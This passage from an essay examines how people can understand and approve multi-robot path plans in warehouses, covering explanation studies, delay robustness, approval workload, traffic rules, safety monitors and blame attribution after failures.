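In *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, Zou (2025) studied what information operators use while they work. In a survey, air traffic controllers and drone experts considered 20 kinds of information about software that routes drones. They thought that information about the traffic and the software's current actions was more useful in normal conditions, and that information about how the algorithm works became more valuable when routing failed. An experiment with live simulated traffic gave similar results. Operators got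 the most use from knowing when a drone and a crewed aircraft would be closest and how far apart they would be. When the software could not find a route, operators looked for what had changed and how the software had searched, partly to get ideas for their own route.

This fits the ARTIMATION result, where experts chose the display that showed the smallest distance and little else. Supervisors might therefore do better with pictures that also show the smallest gap between any two agents and when it occurs. Software would calculate the gap, but the supervisor could check it against a single video frame.

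### What else do people want explained?

People who work with planners have many questions that a proof of safety does not answer. The expert study by Brandao and colleagues gives the fullest list. In hour-long interviews, they asked three industry researchers and one professor when someone might want to know the reasons for a planner's behaviour. The ten experts who answered the questionnaire then explained some animated plans, criticised explanations generated by the team's own programs, and suggested additions to the list. The team stopped recruiting when new answers added no new kinds of question.

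They sorted the questions into five groups:

| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| The plan | Why did this agent wait here for so long? |
| The measure of success | Why isn't this plan the best possible? |
| Consistency | Why does this area always get congested? |
| The algorithm | Why does the planner take so long on this map? |
| The design | Why do I need this many agents? |

Earlier research on explaining plans for many agents had overlooked more than 20 of these kinds of question. Some concern safety, such as why an agent is on a collision course or why two agents are blocking each other.

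Several experts also complained that a sample explanation covered only one agent, when they wanted to know which other agents a change would affect. Others wanted the explanation to identify the single event that often starts congestion, such as one robot blocking a path, which delays a second robot and then a third. Managers might want only the effect on overall performance, while engineers would want to know which settings to change. Even these experts said they sometimes had no good intuition for what a solution with hundreds of robots should look like.

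One interviewee, who worked on mining, construction and transport, doubted that explanations are the most urgent need where people work alongside robots. It may matter more there that robots move as people expect, without needing explanation. A worker who steps into an aisle has no time to study why a robot is turning. Brandao and colleagues reply that people may need a long time to get used to complex behaviour, and that explanations could speed this up. Both can be right, since workers can study explanations in training and then rely on predictable movement when they are near the robots. Even if the interviewee is right about people on the floor, a supervisor who approves a plan from an office still needs some way to judge it.

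The list is a good guide to what experienced developers and researchers want to know. It is less reliable for supervisors, because the study left warehouse engineers and operators to future work. The study also did not measure whether any answer improved a decision.

### Answering "why not this path?"

In many of these questions, the user wants to know why the planner sent a robot along path Y instead of path Z. An answer that compares the two paths is called a contrastive explanation. Brandao and colleagues built three simple programs to produce such answers for their questionnaire.

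The first forces the robot to take path Z, plans again for all the agents and compares the total steps in the two plans. If Z would save the robot 3 steps but add 5 to the other agents' paths, the program's explanation is that Z would make the whole plan worse. If the totals were equal, the explanation would be that the planner chose Y by chance.

The second looks for the priority at which Z would become the better choice. If the robot's steps count w times as much as the other robots' steps, Z is better when 3w > 5, so the robot would need a priority above about 1.67. The program finds this value by trying different values of w and replanning each time, which could be slow with many robots.

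The third looks for a change to the map that would make Z the best path, which might require an obstacle at a certain place on the current route. It worked only where the robot didn't interfere with others. King's College London's publication list, *Explainability*, includes a 2022 workshop paper by Brandao and Setiawan that applies map-based explanations to optimal plans for several agents.

Logic-based methods express the planning problem as a list of rules and use a general-purpose solver to find a plan that obeys them all. Bogatarkan and Erdem's program uses this approach to explain why a robot waits or takes a long route. The rules can cover batteries and slow zones as well as collisions, so the explanation may be that the robot would run out of power on path Z.

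Such answers are weak evidence that path Y is safe, but Bogatarkan describes one function that is closer to what a supervisor needs. An engineer can change a plan and ask whether it would still work. The program either confirms that it would, and may suggest a better alternative, or reports the problem, such as a collision with another robot. A supervisor could use this to test a worry about a particular aisle before approving the plan, though the answer would be only as reliable as the program's rules and map.

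## Can a person approve plans that keep changing?

A supervisor's approval covers only the version of the plan the supervisor reviewed. After that, robots run late, and in large fleets the software replaces the plan every few seconds. Either way, the robots may do something nobody approved.

### A delay that the pictures don't show

In the two-robot plan from earlier, robot A drives through cell 2,2 at time 2, and robot B enters the same cell at time 4. Suppose a worker steps in front of A, and A has to stop in cell 2,2.

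| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on time | 1,2 | 2,2 | 3,2 | 3,2 | 3,2 |
| A one step late | 1,2 | 2,2 | 2,2 | 3,2 | 3,2 |
| A two steps late | 1,2 | 2,2 | 2,2 | 2,2 | 3,2 |
| B | 2,1 | 2,1 | 2,1 | 2,2 | 2,3 |

If A stays in cell 2,2 for one extra step, it leaves just as B enters, which the usual grid rules allow. If A stays for two extra steps, both robots are in the cell at time 4 and collide.

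The supervisor approved two pictures in which no lines touch, but neither picture shows how little delay the plan can tolerate. If the plan had made B wait ten steps longer before crossing, it would have been safe even with A eleven steps late, but the pictures would have looked the same.

Delays like this are routine. *Should I Replan?* (Zahrádka, Woller and colleagues, 2026) lists imprecise control, mechanical problems and people walking into the robots' way among the causes. Some are also long. In simulations, Cao gave each robot a 2 per cent chance per task of stopping for two minutes because of people.

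### Waiting at every cut

One extra rule makes the pictures reliable again. Consecutive pictures must share a time step, and no robot may start its part of the next picture until every robot has finished its part of the current one. Let Cᵢ(A) be the set of cells on A's line in picture i, including both ends. The rule works for these reasons:

- While the fleet is working through picture i, A is always in one of the cells in Cᵢ(A) or moving between two of them, however slowly it goes. The same holds for B and Cᵢ(B).
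- The lines in a valid picture don't touch, so Cᵢ(A) and Cᵢ(B) have no cell in common. A and B therefore can't collide during picture i, whatever their timing.
- When the last robot has finished, every robot is in the cell where its line in picture i ends. Picture i + 1 starts from the same cells, so the argument applies again.

A delay can therefore be any length. In the example, B stays in cell 2,1 until A reports that it has reached cell 3,2, however many extra steps that takes.

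The waiting rule also justifies counting lines as touching whatever the timing, which seemed too strict earlier. A late robot could be anywhere on its line at any time during the segment. The supervisor doesn't need to know the robots' speeds or arrival times.

Without shared steps, the argument fails at the cuts, where a robot could drive into a cell that a late robot had not yet left. A plan can have shared steps if and only if it is what researchers call 1-robust, meaning that no robot enters a cell that another robot occupied one step earlier. The two-robot plan is 1-robust.

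The guarantee covers robots that are late, but not robots that leave their lines or carry loads wider than the map allows for. The controller must also treat a missing message as "not finished". If it counted a silent robot as finished, it could release B while A was still in the way.

On a perfect run the rule costs nothing, because all the robots reach the cut at the same step anyway. When one is late, all the others wait for it. With Cao's 2 per cent chance of a two-minute stop and 30 robots doing one task each, the probability that at least one gets stuck is

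1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

In nearly half of all runs, then, a stuck robot could hold up the other 29, including those whose routes go nowhere near it.

The number of pictures affects how much the robots wait. Zahrádka and colleagues describe a stricter method, the fully synchronized policy, in which all robots wait for the slowest one after every step. A plan with 24 pictures has 23 such waits, while a plan with six has five. Planning for fewer pictures could therefore reduce waiting as well as checking, although each wait would still last until the slowest robot finished.

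### Building in slack or enforcing the order

A planner can instead leave enough time between robots to absorb some delay. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zahrádka, Mužíková and colleagues, 2025) describes k-robust plans, which stay free of collisions even if any number of robots run up to k steps late. The two-robot plan becomes 2-robust if B enters cell 2,2 one step later.

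The added time grows quickly in narrow places. The five robots in the earlier corridor example would need at least k + 1 steps between each robot and the next. If a step lasts one second and the plan has to absorb a two-minute stop, they take 505 steps instead of 25. Slack suits small, frequent delays, but rare long ones need another method.

A program can easily calculate k, which the pictures don't show, by finding the shortest time between two different agents' visits to the same cell and subtracting one step. Printing that number beside the pictures would let the supervisor see how late the robots can safely run.

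Most practical systems instead enforce the planned order in which robots pass through each shared place. The software keeps a graph of the robots' individual movements, with a link wherever one movement has to wait for another. Zahrádka and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that enforcing this order keeps robots safe under any finite delay, as long as the plan has none of the conflicts the method forbids.

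Only robots that depend on the late one, directly or through others, have to wait, which is usually much faster than stopping the fleet at every cut. But in extreme cases, a single delay spreads through the whole fleet.

| Method | Delay it can absorb | Who waits for a late robot |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the timetable | Whatever slack the plan happens to have | Nobody |
| k-robust plan | Up to k steps | Nobody, but the plan is slower from the start |
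| Enforced order | Any finite delay | Robots that depend on the late one |
| Waiting at every cut | Any finite delay | The whole fleet |

Enforcing the order makes the approved pictures less informative. Robot C may be in picture 3 while A is still in picture 1, and no picture shows those two lines together. The robots are still safe, but the supervisor can't confirm that from the pictures. Waiting at cuts is slower, but anyone can understand why it keeps the robots safe.

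Software may also change the order during the run. *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (2020) describes a method that lets robots swap places in the queue for a crossing when one is late. Cao's system also does this, but only if neither robot has started the movements involved. If B then crosses before A, the approved pictures show the wrong order.

Beyond a certain delay, an entirely new plan saves more time. Zahrádka and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on data from 12,000 simulated experiments to predict when replanning would help. It achieved 94.6 per cent of the possible savings. That calculation does not include the time a supervisor would need to approve the new plan.

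### How many approvals an hour?

In a large warehouse, the software would replace the plan often even if no robot were late. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) describes robots that get a new task whenever they finish one, using a warehouse run by the automation company Symbotic as its example. If each of 600 robots finished a task every two minutes, the planner would receive five new destinations a second.

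Amazon has deployed more than a million robots, as Wilkins reported in *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (2026). Most of them transport goods, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese news article based on an interview with an Amazon vice-president. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes models trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of these robots to support planning. The robots work in many buildings, so no single plan covers them all, but one building's plan can still be very large.

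Published simulations give an idea of how often such plans change. *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents LSMART, a warehouse fleet simulator built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Symbotic. They tested up to 2,000 robots, replanning at intervals that included 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. These are research settings, and companies may use others.

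The table shows what approving every plan would take, assuming 48 seconds per plan. That is the earlier rough estimate for checking six pictures of 30 robots, and it is surely too short for 2,000 robots.

| Seconds between plans | Plans an hour | Supervisors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 48 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 24 |
| 5 | 720 | 10 |
| 10 | 360 | 5 |
| 20 | 180 | 3 |

Hiring more supervisors wouldn't solve the problem, because each approval would still arrive 48 seconds late. By then, the planner would have produced two newer plans, even at the slowest rate. It already has to predict where every robot will be when a new plan takes effect, so it could allow for the delay by predicting 48 seconds further ahead. But Yan and colleagues found that these predictions never match the robots' actual progress perfectly, and predicting further ahead would make them less accurate.

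In LSMART, large fleets moved more goods when the planner ran less often and looked further ahead, while the opposite was true for small fleets. But the longest interval tested between plans was ten seconds, so this gives little reason to think a fleet could work well with one approved plan an hour.

Often there is no complete plan to approve. Cao writes that industrial systems don't send robots their full routes, because new tasks and delays make long commitments hard to control. His system releases a limited number of steps at a time and plans the rest later.

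The planning software may change as well. *Late Autumn* (2026) describes AI agents that adapt a general planner to a particular warehouse by editing its code and testing the result in a simulation. Many of the changes make less difference than the random variation between simulation runs, so a change can appear to improve the planner by chance. If such agents kept editing a planner after a person had approved it, that person could not assume that the approval still applied.

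### What a person could approve instead

A person can still approve things that change slowly, or the few plans that matter most. *Late Autumn* notes that warehouses differ greatly, but each keeps the same layout and largely the same processes from day to day. A rule that fits the layout can therefore stay in force through thousands of plans.

| What the person approves | Who verifies what | What remains unseen |
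|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules and one-way lanes | Engineers prove, once per layout, that robots obeying the rules can't collide | Individual routes, traffic jams, and whether the software obeys the rules |
| Reserved zones | A program admits one robot at a time to each zone, and engineers test the program | Robots that have lost track of their position, and people or objects inside a zone |
| Limits for a safety monitor | The monitor checks speeds and distances while robots move, and an outside assessor tests the monitor | Why a robot is where it is, and anything the sensors miss |
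| Exceptional plans only | Software checks ordinary plans, and the supervisor checks the rest | Dangerous plans that the software treats as ordinary |

Traffic rules that make aisles one-way prevent head-on collisions whatever the planner does, and the supervisor can check the directions on a single map. The rules also have to cover crossings and robots that follow each other. Even then, robots can get stuck. If four robots fill a one-way loop of four cells and none may enter a cell until it is empty, none can ever move.

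Industry already relies heavily on hand-written traffic rules and reserved areas. Cao says their safety logic is "explicit and easy to certify", but they waste space because they allow for the worst case everywhere. His system, which plans more flexibly, moved over 30 per cent more goods. A site that handles explosives might accept moving fewer goods, but an online grocer probably would not.

A preference built into the planner is much weaker than a rule. *Conflict Mitigation in Shared Environments using Flow-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Heuer, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used records of how people usually move through a building to penalise some robot routes. This reduced conflicts between robots and people by up to 55 per cent, with little effect on how much work the robots did. A supervisor could sensibly approve the map of people's usual movements, but would have to remember that at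 least 45 per cent of the conflicts remained.

With **reserved zones**, the supervisor approves a map of areas that only one robot may enter at a time. Large zones are easy to understand but slow traffic down. If robots drive down a 40-metre aisle at 1 metre per second, 90 robots an hour can use it as a single zone, and 360 can if it is divided into four 10-metre zones, ignoring the robots' own length.

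Zones can also move with the plan. In effect, each picture in a valid series reserves a strip of floor for each robot until the next cut. Bogatarkan uses wider strips, called tunnels, each containing a robot's existing route and the cells within a set distance of it. When something changes, the program may revise the route only inside the tunnel. This is meant to avoid sudden route changes, which could distract or endanger people working nearby.

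Tunnels could make one approval last longer. If no two tunnels touched within a picture, and all robots waited at the cuts, the software could change any route inside its tunnel without a new approval. Bogatarkan's tunnels may overlap, so her program still has to check every revised plan for collisions. Keeping the tunnels apart would take more pictures or more floor space, which might not be practical in a busy warehouse.

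A **safety monitor** is a separate program, preferably with its own sensors, that stops robots before they get too close. It works the same way whichever plan the robots are following and however often that plan changes, so the supervisor approves only the limits, such as a maximum speed near people and a minimum distance between robots.

Choosing these limits takes some care. Suppose robots A and B drive towards each other at speeds v(A) and v(B), brake at rates b(A) and b(B), and start braking τ seconds after the monitor detects the danger. The distance they need is

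d = v(A)²/2b(A) + v(B)²/2b(B) + (v(A) + v(B)) × τ

The forklifts in Cao's simulations drive at up to 1.6 metres per second and brake at up to 0.8 metres per second squared. If braking starts after a half-second delay, two forklifts driving towards each other at full speed need 4.8 metres to stop without colliding. A supervisor might approve a limit of 3 metres because it sounds generous, but the forklifts would then collide. If the monitor applied the 4.8-metre limit to every pair, however, it would constantly stop forklifts passing safely in parallel lanes, so it must also account for their directions.

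Cao's system has a component resembling a monitor that releases a stretch of a robot's path only if the robot can drive to the end of it without a collision or a deadlock. But this component is part of the same system as the planner and uses the same data about the robots' shapes, so an error in that data would affect both.

A monitor also needs a safe fallback. Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot, though less so if the robot is carrying a leaking drum through the only exit. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its monitor has to find a safe manoeuvre, as the collision-avoidance system TCAS does.

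Software can approve ordinary plans and refer only unusual ones to a person, such as those in which a robot carries a hazardous load or has to leave its usual route. If there were 360 plans an hour and one in a hundred was unusual, the supervisor would review three or four an hour and have enough time to study each one properly.

Exceptions may be far more common than that. The same Chinese article reports that Vulcan, an Amazon robot arm that takes goods from shelves, handed about 19.4 per cent of requests over to people in early 2025 because it could not plan the task. Vulcan doesn't plan routes for a fleet, and people took over its work instead of approving its plans. But a similar rate among 360 plans an hour would require about 70 decisions an hour, or one every 51 seconds.

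The robots also need something safe to do while the supervisor decides. In LSMART, when the planner fails to find a plan in time, a simpler program takes over at once or the robots wait in place. A person might want to see the backup program's plan because it is unusual, but there is no time to show it.

Approving exceptions works best when the exceptional job can be separated from the rest. A warehouse could clear an area once a day, have a supervisor approve pictures of the four robots that will move the solvent drums, and make those robots wait at every cut. The other robots could keep working elsewhere under traffic rules and a monitor.

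### Who is to blame when a run goes wrong?

After an accident, investigators have to work out which events caused it, and delays often combine. Suppose A's wheels slip and hold it in cell 2,2 for one extra step, and then a worker walks in front of it and delays it by another step. Neither delay alone would have caused the collision with B.

In *Blame Attribution for Multi-Agent Path Finding Execution Failures*, Natan, Stern and Kalech (2023) propose dividing the blame using Shapley values, a method from game theory. For each event, a program calculates how much adding it worsens the outcome, averaged over every order in which the events could be added. In the example, each delay worsens the outcome in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the blame.

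The method also works for lost time. If the first event alone would delay the fleet by 10 seconds, the second alone would cause no delay, and both together would delay it by 30 seconds, the method assigns 20 seconds of the blame to the first event and 10 to the second. With 20 events there are more than a million combinations, so Natan and colleagues developed an algorithm that evaluates only some of them, which introduces a small error.

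These shares depend on which events the investigators include. If a technician had switched off a monitor that would have stopped B, the collision needed three events and each gets a third. If the investigators leave out the technician, the wheels and the worker get half each. The calculation also doesn't determine whether approving a plan with only one step of slack was a mistake. If the investigators count the approval as a fault, the supervisor takes a share of the blame for a weakness that the pictures didn't show, much as Elish warned.

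Approving limits instead of plans makes responsibility easier to trace. Suppose two forklifts collide head-on at a site where the supervisor approved a minimum distance of 3 metres. Investigators can check the records to see how far apart the forklifts were when the monitor reacted. If they were only 1 metre apart, the fault lies with whoever built or maintained the monitor. If they were 3 metres apart but needed 4.8 metres to stop, the fault lies with whoever chose the limit.
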